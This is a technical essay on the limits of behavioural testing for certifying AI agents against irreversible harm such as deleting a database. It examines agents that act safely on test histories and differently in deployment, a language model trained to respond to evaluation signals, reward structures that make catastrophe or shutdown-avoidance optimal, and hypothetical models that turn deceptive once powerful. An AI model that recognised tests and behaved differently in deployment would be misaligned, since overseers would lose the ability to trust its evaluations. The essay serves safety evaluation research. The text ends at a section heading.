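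The agent's regret is still provably linear if every situation it meets is far from any familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is at distance 1,000, and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance. Every commitment earns 1 in the good world and loses 999 in the bad one, and a fair coin decides which world the agent is in. An agent that ever commits must make its first commitment without any evidence about which world it is in. Half the time it loses 999, so its average regret is at least 499.5. An agent that never commits gives up 1,000 in the good world and nothing in the bad one, for an average of 500. Any agent's average regret is therefore at least 499.5, so its regret must be at least that high in at least one of the two worlds.

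The last line of the printed proof multiplies the bound by the smaller of two probabilities, that the agent commits at some point and that it never does. That factor could be zero, which would make the bound useless. The theorem still holds without the factor, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the average loss therefore cannot fall below the smaller of the two losses.

Liaw and Plaut also show that an algorithm with no caution, which always commits in the first round, has infinite expected regret for some reward functions if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite. Their own algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops committing wherever its evidence already shows that doing so causes harm. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its regret per round shrinks towards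 zero. This guarantee requires that reward changes gradually and that abstention is safe. It also weakens exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it is most informative for problems with few features.

Kosoy describes two common approaches to traps in reinforcement learning theory, where agents learn from rewards. The first assumes that the environment contains no traps. The second divides time into episodes and either resets the environment after each one or doesn't count earlier falls into traps against the agent. If the class of environments is general enough, algorithms that achieve low regret in this second sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. A replica that an engineer restores after every purge has the same episodic structure. An agent that learns there loses nothing by trying the purge, so it can perform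 well on the replica and still habitually try it.

### What a check is worth

The two-world limit no longer applies if the agent can find out which world it is in before it acts. Even without a check, background knowledge may settle the choice. Suppose the company knows from an audit that 1 per cent of volumes like this one have no second copy. With a gain of g = 1 and a loss of L = 1000, purging is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.01 on average, so the agent should abstain. If q is the probability that volume 7 is the only copy, purging breaks even when (1 − q)g = qL, or q = g/(g + L), which is about 0.1 per cent in this example.

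The formula is the same as the one for the best p. At this value of q, the average regret (1 − q)(1 − p)g + qpL equals gL/(g + L) for every p. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two quantities it averages, so every policy has at least that much regret in one of the worlds. This proves the two-world limit again without finding the best policy.

Now suppose the agent can look up the volume in a backup catalogue that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not a second copy exists. Out of 10,000 volumes, 100 have no second copy. The catalogue is right about 99 of these and wrongly shows a second copy for one. Of the other 9,900, it is right about 9,801 and wrongly shows no second copy for 99.

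After a clear result, the probability that the volume is the only copy is therefore 1 in 9,802, or about 0.01 per cent. This is well below the threshold, so purging is justified. After an alarm, the probability is 99 out of 198, or one half, and the agent should leave the volume alone. Over 10,000 volumes, purging every cleared volume gains 9,801 and loses 1,000, a net gain of about 0.88 per volume. Purging without looking loses 9.01 per volume and never purging gains nothing, so consulting the catalogue is worthwhile if doing so reduces the gain by less than 0.88 per volume.

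Whether one check is enough depends on the stakes and the starting probability. If 10 per cent of volumes had no second copy, a clear result would leave a probability of 0.11 per cent, just above the threshold, and the agent should still abstain. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.001 per cent, and one clear result would not be enough even with a starting probability of 1 per cent. A second clear result would reduce the probability to about 0.0001 per cent and justify the purge, if the two checks fail independently. Two catalogues copied from the same faulty inventory will contain the same errors, so checking the second adds almost no evidence.

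Without a trustworthy starting probability, one check lowers the agent's worst-case regret from 0.999 to 0.91 at best. To achieve this, the agent must purge with a probability of only about 0.09 after a clear result, because a 1 per cent error rate multiplied by a loss of 1,000 still gives an expected loss of 10. With two independent checks, the worst-case regret falls to about 0.09.

An agent that guards against catastrophe without settling on a single prior can perform worse when the world is relatively safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) illustrates this with a simple experiment in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two arms that normally give a reward of 1 or 0. In the risky world, the arm that gives 1 more often also has some chance of giving −1000. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to being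 in the risky world, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible probabilities and ranks its actions by their worst expected value over that set. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the catastrophic arm, but in a relatively safe world it has substantially higher regret than the ordinary agents because it keeps guarding against a danger that is mostly absent.

A check is useful only if it comes before the agent commits and does no irreversible harm itself. The "Heaven or Hell" problem has no such check. Agents designed to defer to a mentor, such as those of Plaut and colleagues, get the missing information from a person.

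An agent could learn to recognise the test from the added check, because a replica always has an original and an accurate catalogue would therefore report a second copy of every volume. If the evaluator removes the catalogue to prevent this, the agent loses its only means of telling a safe purge from a disastrous one. One solution is to have the test catalogue report some of the replica's volumes as only copies. The evaluator can then reasonably expect the agent to purge when the catalogue reports a second copy and abstain when it reports an only copy, because the histories now differ.

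### When catastrophe pays

Even an agent with perfect information can destroy the database if its reward favours doing so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a result of this kind in Proposition 1. The agent acts in a finite POMDP and maximises the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. One action shuts the agent down, after which it receives no reward. Another tampers with the reward, so that every later step gives a constant r̄, more than twice the largest genuine reward. The environment also has catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which give the agent a positive reward.

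Nayebi adds a new state to this environment, which the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state. The new state pays r̄/2 at every step, which is more than any genuine reward, so the best plan is to reach it. According to the proposition, the optimal policy then enters a catastrophic state with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose the company rewards its data agent for money saved on storage, and routine housekeeping saves 1 a day. The storage provider also pays a rebate of 10 a day to any customer whose account is completely empty. With γ = 0.99, housekeeping is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total and the rebate is worth 1,000. An agent that maximises this reward will empty the account, even if that takes a week. The replica has no billing account and so no rebate, which makes housekeeping the best policy there. The transfer argument does not protect against this, because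 the agent sees the provider's price list only in production.

The proposition depends heavily on the rewards it assumes. If the designer had attached a large penalty to an empty account, the optimal policy would leave the data alone. The argument works equally well if the agent can see the whole state, because the problem comes from rewarding something people don't want, not from hidden information. The proposition also describes an agent that finds the optimal policy, and a language model with frozen weights may be nothing like that.

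The construction also has two problems. Tampering gives a reward of r̄ per step, twice that of the new state, so an agent that can tamper will do so and ignore the new state. The new state's reward may also be too small to justify a long detour through low-reward states if it is only slightly larger than the genuine rewards. The proof works if the agent cannot tamper and the new state's reward is large enough to make up for the delay, and both conditions are easy to arrange in an invented example.

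Nayebi concludes that no single reward, maximised in this way, keeps an agent corrigible (open to correction and shutdown) in every environment with these features. One constructed case is enough to refute the claim that a reward does so. It also refutes the claim that a reward-maximising agent with a clean record on the replica must be safe in production. But anyone free to choose the rewards can make almost any behaviour optimal, and the proposition does not show how often real environments offer a reward that an agent can reach by causing a catastrophe. Nayebi proposes changing the agent's design to give several safety objectives priority over the task reward, including one that penalises irreversible effects.

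### Shields learned from accidents

Another way to prevent dangerous actions is to block them outside the policy. A shield is a filter that marks each pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield removes the unsafe options and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. If engineers know which pairs are dangerous, they can write the shield before deployment.

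*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) considers the case in which nobody knows the dangerous state-action pairs in advance. The shield starts as an empty table. Each time an action turns out to be catastrophic, the agent adds the pair to the table and never takes that action in that state again. Several agents can share one table, so after one self-driving car crashes, the whole fleet avoids repeating the mistake. In a simple simulated environment, agents with this shield had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than agents trained with the same learning method alone. They also did better than several existing methods for safe learning.

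This method aims to avoid repeating mistakes, and Shperberg and colleagues state that catastrophic pairs nobody foresaw "must be experienced once". Filling a table with 50 unforeseen pairs therefore takes 50 catastrophes. A large fleet may be able to tolerate this if each accident affects one car. A company with a single database would record its first entry only after losing the data, too late for the entry to be of use.

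The company could instead fill the table during testing, since it can restore the replica after every purge. Someone would then have to mark a purge as catastrophic even though no data was lost, and the replica would have to contain the situations that are dangerous in production. A shield can therefore be learned only from catastrophes that somebody survives or from a simulation that reproduces them.

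The mistake can also be hard to identify. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state, until the chain ends in disaster. The real mistake is the action that led into the chain, even though the last action comes immediately before the harm. If the data agent cancels a backup contract in January and a disk fails in June, the dangerous action came five months before the loss. The study avoids this problem by assuming that the agent learns at once whether an action was catastrophic. It also assumes that the environment is discrete and that the table fits in memory.

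The table has separate entries for purging volume 7 when it has a second copy and when it does not. If the shield can read only the same log as the agent, it cannot determine which entry applies. It must either block the purge in both cases or allow it in both, so it faces the same trade-off as the agent.

A classifier trained on past mistakes could prevent some first accidents by recognising new situations that resemble those mistakes. Its value depends on the assumption that new dangerous situations resemble past ones. Shperberg and colleagues warn that such a classifier may also block safe actions or allow an agent to repeat a mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theoretical work on irreversible harm may be limited because it is unclear how an agent should learn about a new action without trying it.

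### Finding a safe policy

Even if the company knows every transition and observation probability in its environment, it may be unable to compute a policy that does the job and almost never destroys anything. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that when states are hidden and the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold.

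The proof uses a known result about probabilistic finite automata. These are simple machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string brings it to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. If each symbol stands for an action, the string is a plan that an agent carries out without observing anything. A program can try longer and longer plans and stop if it finds one that works. If no such plan exists, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when to give up.

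*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that the problem is therefore undecidable even for an agent that receives no observations. Madani and colleagues prove similar results for several other objectives, including avoiding certain states, which is closer to what the company wants.

A limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because a program can in principle try every policy, but the problem remains very hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding an optimal policy with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and all known methods for solving such problems can take exponentially long. When the agent observes the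 full state, finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

The difference comes largely from the number of histories. With five possible commands and ten possible log lines, each step can go 50 ways, so there are about 10^51 histories of 30 steps. An agent that sees the true state can ignore the history, while an agent that doesn't may need a different action for each one.

### Checking a policy that already exists

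A company about to deploy an agent already has a policy and wants to know whether that particular policy is dangerous. This is a different problem, and it can be much easier.

Whether an agent is safe is undecidable if the agent can be any computer program. Nayebi proves this by taking an arbitrary program and building an agent that runs it silently, then commits a forbidden act if the program ever stops. A general method for deciding whether agents are safe would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The argument requires an agent with unlimited time and memory.

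For a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised procedure can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. Simulation can do this only if violations, when possible, are not too rare. An agent that misbehaves for one random seed out of 2^200 has a non-zero probability of violation, but no feasible number of simulated runs would reveal it. Reading the agent's code might not help either, because the agent could be written to misbehave only when the seed solves a puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

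The easy case is a fixed policy with a small, finite memory in a known, finite environment. Each combination of an environment state and a memory state becomes one state of a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Let x_i be the probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state from state i. Then x_i is 1 if state i is catastrophic and 0 if no catastrophic state is reachable from it. For every other state,

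x_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j,

where P_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j. This is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes.

Suppose that volume 7 is the only copy and is either in normal use or full. Each week in normal use, it stays that way with probability 0.9, fills up with probability 0.08 and goes safely out of service with probability 0.02. When it is full, the agent purges it with probability 0.001 and otherwise archives some files, which returns it to normal use. Writing x for the probability of an eventual purge from normal use and y for the probability when the volume is full, we have

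x = 0.9x + 0.08y and y = 0.001 + 0.999x.

The solution is x ≈ 0.0040 and y ≈ 0.0050. An agent that purges a full volume once in a thousand times therefore has about a 0.4 per cent chance of destroying this one before it goes out of service. The calculation requires no test runs and covers every possible sequence of events, however long or unlikely.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers carry out such calculations on a larger scale. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one of them, Storm, on a children's board game. The players throw a die to collect fruit from four trees, and win if they pick it all before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states, and Storm calculates that the best strategy wins with a probability of 0.631.

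Storm can then hold that strategy fixed and calculate how likely it is to achieve a goal it was not designed for. The best strategy for winning has a 0.773 probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.912 for a strategy designed to collect cherries. The company similarly wants to know how often its agent, which was trained to manage storage, will do something else.

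Partial observation makes the best strategy harder to find, but often not impossible. Volk and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, though a computer may still be able to solve a particular one. Storm therefore calculates lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability. In one version of the game, somebody secretly steals fruit before play begins. A player who could see what was missing would win with a probability of 0.666. For players who cannot see it, Storm's bounds agree at 0.660, although the calculation takes significantly longer.

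Limiting an agent's memory can also make a problem decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether policies with little memory can bring the probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as desired. This problem is NP-complete, as the title states, so it is decidable but probably slow to solve in the worst cases.

### Why the equations are out of reach for AI systems

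A language-model agent with a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) and a finite disk for its notes has a finite number of memory states. In a finite environment, its probability of ever purging a protected volume is therefore the solution to a finite set of linear equations. The problem is decidable, although the company still can't solve the equations.

One obstacle is the size of the policy. Suppose a model reads only 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^4,699 possible inputs, and each could give different probabilities for the next command. The model's weights describe the policy far more compactly, but that doesn't make the policy easy to check. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions in POMDPs that run for a finite number of steps. Even calculating the expected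 reward of one such policy is complete for a class called PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Problems of this kind involve counting how many of enormously many possible outcomes have some property, and nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them exactly. Finding the best policy with a short description is thought to be harder still.

Size is a problem even in the orchard game, where the optimal strategy lists choices for thousands of states. When Volk and colleagues compress it into a decision tree, the tree has 15 layers. They get a small decision tree only after supplying a helpful concept, which fruit tree has the most fruit left, and searching for a strategy that uses it.

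The company also lacks a model of its environment. It would need the probability of every message a customer might send, every mistake an employee might make and every way a disk might fail. Small errors in these numbers can matter a great deal. In the orchard game, each face of the die has a probability of 1/6, or 6/36. If these probabilities may lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable chance of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. Volk and colleagues found that this small change in the die affects the result much more than the players' strategy does.

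The numerical error must also be small compared with the risk being checked. Storm's default precision is one in a million, which is too coarse to confirm that a harm has a probability below one in a million. The company could set the solver to a higher precision, but it could not know its customers and staff as precisely.

A behavioural test avoids both obstacles because the agent supplies the policy and the test environment supplies the transitions, so nobody has to write them down. But each run follows only one path through the Markov chain, while the equations cover all the paths at once. If one run in a million ends in a purge, the equations include that outcome with its correct weight, but 10,000 test runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a run.

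## How safe and unsafe systems can produce the same test results

A fault that appears in one run out of a million will eventually turn up if the company does enough runs, but some faults never turn up because the histories that trigger them cannot arise in the test. Liu proves in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that in the second case an evaluator cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

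### Copying a safe policy

The proof starts with a safe policy and changes it only on histories that cannot occur during the test. Suppose the test lasts thirty days and deployment lasts a year. Let B, the bad set, contain every history in which the agent finds volume 7 full after day 90. These histories can arise in deployment but not in the test. Let π_safe be a policy that never purges a protected volume. Define a second policy, π_copy, that gives every command the same probability as π_safe on all histories outside B and purges volume 7 on every history in B.

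The probability of any record that the test can produce is again a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's. The environment's probabilities are the same for both agents because they take the same test. The agents' own probabilities are the same because no test history, and no part of one, lies in B. Each record therefore has the same probability whether the company is testing π_safe or π_copy.

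Anything the evaluator calculates from the records therefore has the same distribution for both agents, whether it is a score, a grade from another model or a statistic over thousands of runs. If the company's rule passes π_safe 95 per cent of the time, it also passes π_copy 95 per cent of the time. For every rule, the chance of rejecting the safe agent and the chance of accepting the unsafe one add up to 1. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must choose between purging and abstaining without knowing whether a second copy exists.

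Choosing each task based on earlier answers does not help distinguish the two agents, because both give the same answers with the same probabilities, so the evaluator would choose the next task in the same way for either. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves a related limit on adaptive questioning for triggers that the test can reach but rarely does.

In deployment, the two agents behave identically until they enter B, so they enter it equally often. If volume 7 fills up after day 90 in 40 per cent of deployments, π_copy destroys it in 40 per cent of deployments despite a perfect test record. The bound p_use ≤ C · p_test + u, where u is the probability of histories that the test does not cover, allows for this failure rate. When p_test is zero, the bound equals u, and π_copy fails at that rate, so no analysis of the test records could lower the bound.

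The argument assumes that the test cannot reach the bad set and that the system might have any of a class of policies that can differ there. If the test reaches the bad set even rarely, it is no longer impossible to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, but the evaluator needs more runs.

The premise about policies can fail for simple systems. Suppose the agent is a ten-line script whose only inputs are how full a volume is and how old its files are. It cannot treat day 91 differently from day 12, so testing every combination of fullness and age shows everything it will do. A neural network that reads the whole log may be able to count the days and act differently on day 91.

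The proof shows that a clean test record is not enough on its own to certify a system. It does not assume that π_copy can detect a test or that anyone designed π_copy, and it does not give the probability that a real system resembles π_copy. Liu still considers behavioural tests useful for debugging and for estimating risk under the conditions tested, but argues that they can certify a system for deployment only when combined with further assumptions or other evidence.

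### Signals that give the test away

An evaluation-aware agent responds to a signal, which might be the format of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro requires only that the mutual information between this signal and the presence of a test is greater than zero. Mutual information measures how much seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the test, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The signal therefore doesn't have to identify the test with certainty.

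In this framework, a hypothesis about the system's alignment fixes its policy for every history. Two hypotheses are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. The hypotheses equivalent to the true one form its indistinguishability set. Test results can narrow the possibilities to this set but cannot show which member is true.

Theorem 1 in the paper has three conditions:

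- The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies respond to the signal.
- Two different hypotheses give policies that agree on every observed history and disagree on some others.

Under these conditions, no test that observes only those histories can determine which of the two hypotheses is true.

The proof relies only on the last condition. If two policies agree wherever the evaluator looks, their records have the same probabilities, whether or not either policy responds to a signal. The other two conditions are reasons to expect such a pair to exist, since a finite test leaves some histories unobserved and a signal gives a policy an easy way to treat them differently. If the agent's history includes everything it sees, it includes the signal, and the theorem becomes a case of the copying argument. Santos-Grueiro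 presents the theorem as a conditional result, which might not hold for policies too simple to represent context.

The less an agent's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between test and deployment. Being in a test can affect the agent's action only through these observations, so the action cannot contain more information about whether it is in a test than the observations do. If test and deployment are equally likely beforehand, Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between the agent's actions in the two is at most √(2I), where I is the information the observations give about whether the agent is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

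The log line about a real customer's invoice appears in about 4.9 per cent of deployments and in no tests. It leaks about 0.017 nats of information, so the formula allows purge rates to differ by up to 0.19. The true maximum is 0.049, so the formula's limit is nearly four times too high here. To guarantee a difference below one in a million with this formula, the company would have to reduce the leak to less than a trillionth of a nat.

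A simulation in the same paper shows how much a test can miss. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal, and some tiles are fatal lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround a bridge. In deployment the guardrails are present only half the time, but the lava is just as dangerous. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path if it sees guardrails everywhere, and otherwise takes a risky short cut.

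In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed nine times and the agent that takes short cuts failed eight times. In deployment, the careful agent's failure rate was 0.024 per cent and the other agent's was 48.4 per cent. The evaluator could have exposed the difference by removing the guardrails from some test layouts, but would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that has no preference for shortcuts but relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. This is ordinary fragility, and an agent with this weakness can also produce good test results.

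### A demonstration with a language model

Santos-Grueiro also produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, that gives one harmless label when its instructions signal a test and a different harmless label when they signal deployment. On new prompts, the model gave the intended label every time under both of the signals it had learned.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the signals while keeping their meaning, with these results:

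| | Test label | Deployment label | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 reworded test signals | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| 1,440 reworded deployment signals | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model gave the intended label in 459 of the 2,880 cases, or 15.9 per cent. When it gave either label, it chose the intended one 47.8 per cent of the time, which Santos-Grueiro interprets partly as uncertainty about which policy is active. The counts suggest a simpler explanation, that rewording almost completely removed one of the model's two behaviours rather than making it waver between them. The model gave the test label in 959 of the 960 cases where it gave either label, and the test label was the intended one in about half of those cases.

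A hidden behaviour can be hard for an evaluator to find. Someone who knew that a deployment signal existed, but not its wording, would have seen the deployment label once in 1,440 attempts.

The demonstration establishes that a modern language model can hold a policy of this kind. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that it shows deception or measures the risk from systems in use. The signal was an explicit statement that an evaluation was under way, which the evaluator could have left out. Real signals might be subtler and harder to remove. The model also chose between two labels, which is much simpler than working safely on a task for a month and then destroying a database.

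### Dispositions that lapse

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) makes a broader claim that does not depend on any signal. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but the same argument applies with a later one.

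The same reasoning applies to any good disposition and any finite record of behaviour, because the record always fits another disposition too, under which the good behaviour later stops. Arvan adds that no language model has ever had power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure, so no safety test has examined how a model would behave with such power. Researchers can only simulate such control and hope that the results carry over. In Liu's terms, the situations in which a model has real power form a bad set that the test cannot reach.

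Arvan concludes that nobody can find out whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves, even by studying its internal workings. The claim about internal workings goes further than the copying argument, which covers only inputs and outputs. Two programs that behave identically in every test can still have different code, and anyone who can read code can see whether a ten-line script checks the date. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way, but that is a limit of current methods, and the copying argument doesn't show that it is permanent.

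Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives a more exact account of what examining a program can achieve. Jilk represents a standard of conduct as a set of good histories. The standard must forbid something, and an agent that has behaved well so far must always have a good action available. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide in general whether other programs compute a function with a given non-trivial property. Jilk uses the theorem to reach much the same conclusion as Nayebi, that no procedure can determine for every agent whether it always acts well.

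The printed proof has gaps that two extra conditions would close. First, a program must be able to decide which histories are good. Second, whatever the agent observes after an action must not change whether the action was good. A rule that permits a purge only if nobody complains the following week would break the second condition, because the agent has to act before it knows whether anyone will complain.

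Jilk's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular agent will never issue a bad command. Such a proof is possible, for example, for an agent that issues no commands at all. For a useful agent that learns, the proof would have to cover every sequence of inputs that might shape it, and the developer would have to repeat the work after each change to the code. Jilk expects this to be extremely laborious.

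Even a successful proof might cover only the agent's commands, not their effects. Jilk points out that connecting the two requires a model of the world, and that no available model is complete. For example, a proof that the data agent purges only volumes with a second copy listed in the catalogue would not protect the company if the catalogue were wrong.

As an alternative to examining models, Arvan recommends the methods societies use on people, such as incentives, policing and deterrence. But the argument applies to these too, because an agent that will always respond to deterrence and one that will stop once it has enough power could have the same record so far.

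### Bridges, drugs and induction

Arvan's pair of rules is a version of an old philosophical problem. *Again With the Grue!* (Roberts, 2014) explains that Hume asked what good reason we have to expect observed patterns to continue. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue", for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

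One objection to Arvan comes from how bridges and drugs are tested. If engineers drive loaded lorries over a new bridge and it holds, the results fit the hypothesis that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but also the hypothesis that it can do so only until 1 January 2028. Likewise, a drug that harmed nobody in trials may become poisonous in 2028. If evidence that fits both hypotheses can never justify a certificate, regulators should not certify any bridge or drug. But they plainly can have good reasons to certify them, so something must be wrong with the argument.

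Even when the evidence fits both hypotheses, there can be reasons to prefer one. Engineers who load-test a bridge already know that the strength of steel depends on things like load, corrosion and fatigue, not on the date. That knowledge comes from outside the test, and it lets them use the result to judge whether the bridge will hold next year.

A bridge does not behave differently when someone inspects it, but an AI agent may, because the text it reads may reveal the test. Santos-Grueiro's argument centres on this difference. The evaluator's choice of test affects both which interactions the evaluator sees and how the agent behaves in them, whereas ordinary statistical inference usually assumes that measurement does not change the source of the data. Drug trials are an intermediate case, because patients may respond to the belief that they are receiving treatment. Blinding deals with this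 by hiding who receives the drug, much as a convincing replica of the deployment environment hides the test from an agent.

This reply works against agents that respond to signs of a test, but not against π_copy, which purges volume 7 if it finds the volume full after day 90 and does not need to recognise a test. A bridge can also fail under conditions it has never met, such as a flood higher than any so far. Engineers deal with such cases by calculating how the structure responds to forces they have never applied to it. The data agent differs because there is no comparable theory of how its behaviour depends on its history.

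Defenders of testing can answer that training makes some policies far more likely than others. *A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem* (Dagher) describes how Bayesian treatments of Goodman's riddle take this approach, treating the riddle as a question about how to assign probabilities. Suppose that before any tests, the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its agent is safe, a 9 per cent chance that it is openly dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that it is a copy like π_copy. An openly dangerous agent purges a protected volume in one test run out of ten. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the agent is openly dangerous falls to about three in a million, and the probability that it is safe rises to 98.9 per cent.

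The probability that the agent is a copy rises slightly, to 1.1 per cent. More clean runs will not reduce it, because a safe agent and a copy are equally likely to produce them. If a copy would destroy the database in 40 per cent of deployments, the remaining risk is about 0.44 per cent. Testing has removed most of the initial risk, but certifying a risk of one in a million would require the probability of a copy to be about 2.5 in a million or less before testing. The company has to get that figure from knowledge about training.

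A general preference for simple policies may not make unsafe exceptions unlikely enough to ignore. Suppose each extra bit in a policy's description halves its probability. Adding an exception to a safe policy takes c bits to express that there is an exception and k more to specify the trigger, so any particular exception has 2^−(c+k) times the probability of the plain policy. But k bits can specify up to 2^k triggers, so all the exceptions together may have as much as 2^−c times the probability of the plain policy, which is about a thousandth if c is 10. The company has to count them all because any one of them could lead to the loss of the database.

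Santos-Grueiro responds to the argument from simplicity by pointing out that ordinary training methods were enough to produce the Llama model, so they do not reliably exclude policies of this kind. This is a fair objection to the claim that such policies cannot be learned. But the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, so it provides little evidence about how often training for good behaviour would produce such a policy by accident.

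*The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses deliberately unrealistic examples to argue that evaluations are useful but need supporting assumptions. It suggests that readers who are sure an example does not apply to current models consider how they know this.

### What a world model would allow an observer to predict

Under strong enough assumptions, an agent's observed behaviour limits what it could do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts as if guided by an internal model of causes and effects, and that it chooses whatever this model rates highest. The paper also assumes grounding, which means that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it is observed. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the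 utility the agent is trying to maximise.

Many internal models may fit these observations. For each one, the observer can calculate the preference gap, which is the utility the agent expects from one decision minus the utility it expects from a second. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive under every model that fits, the observer can rule out the second decision.

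The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, and two of these types (40 per cent of patients) have a particular level of blood pressure. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to this level. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer for them.

The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who were already at this level. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one of them, so this group contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap in favour of treatment 1. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent at this level. The AI might believe that only treatment 1 would work for them, which adds 0.6, or that only treatment 0 would, which subtracts 0.6. The gap lies between −0.4 and 0.8, which is 60 per cent of the possible scale. This range includes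 zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The width of the range depends on how much of the new setting the observer has seen. If treatment 1 kept the same advantage among patients at this level, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if these patients made up more than two thirds of the original group. The unseen patients correspond to the uncovered histories in the copying argument, but here the assumptions about the agent limit what it can do with the patients the observer has seen.

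Relaxing the assumptions usually widens the range, as further versions of the example show:

| What the observer assumes | Range of the gap in favour of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions above, and everyone at the same blood pressure level | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's predictions may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90 per cent of cases where the observed measure is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
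| The AI moves to a population where 90 per cent have this level, for reasons unknown | −0.55 to 1 |
| Something about the environment changes, but nobody knows how | −1 to 1 |

The last row follows from a theorem. If the AI knows that part of its environment has changed and the observer does not know how the AI interprets the change, the record cannot rule out any decision, however much data it contains. The same is true if the AI's real goal may be unrelated to the utility that the observer measures.

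These results are compatible with Liu's because Bellot and colleagues restrict how policies can vary outside the test. An agent that pursues a known goal using an accurate world model cannot start purging full volumes after day 90 for no reason. It is less clear whether language-model agents satisfy these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents learn world models if they can adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment, but an agent with such a model may not always choose the action it rates highest.

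Where the assumptions hold, the method can show that an agent that always maximises utility has zero probability of carrying out a purge, which counting test runs cannot show. Such an agent never takes an action that it rates below an alternative. If the agent maximises only approximately, the utility gap between the purge and the alternative has to exceed a margin that reflects how poorly the agent distinguishes between options.

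For irreversible actions, the data this method needs is hard to obtain. The observer must see every decision and its consequences, including the purge. On the replica, an engineer restores the volume after a purge, so an agent that predicts the replica perfectly will expect a purge there to do no lasting harm. In production, a purge would destroy the only copy. To predict whether the agent will do this, the observer needs to know what the agent believes about a loss that neither of them has seen.

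## How many tests a rare irreversible action requires

Rare events are hard to rule out even with a perfect test. Suppose the replica matches production exactly, the test can reach every dangerous history, and each run is an independent draw from the situations the agent will meet in deployment. The purge rate is then the same in testing as in deployment, and the company only has to show that it is low enough.

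### What a clean record shows

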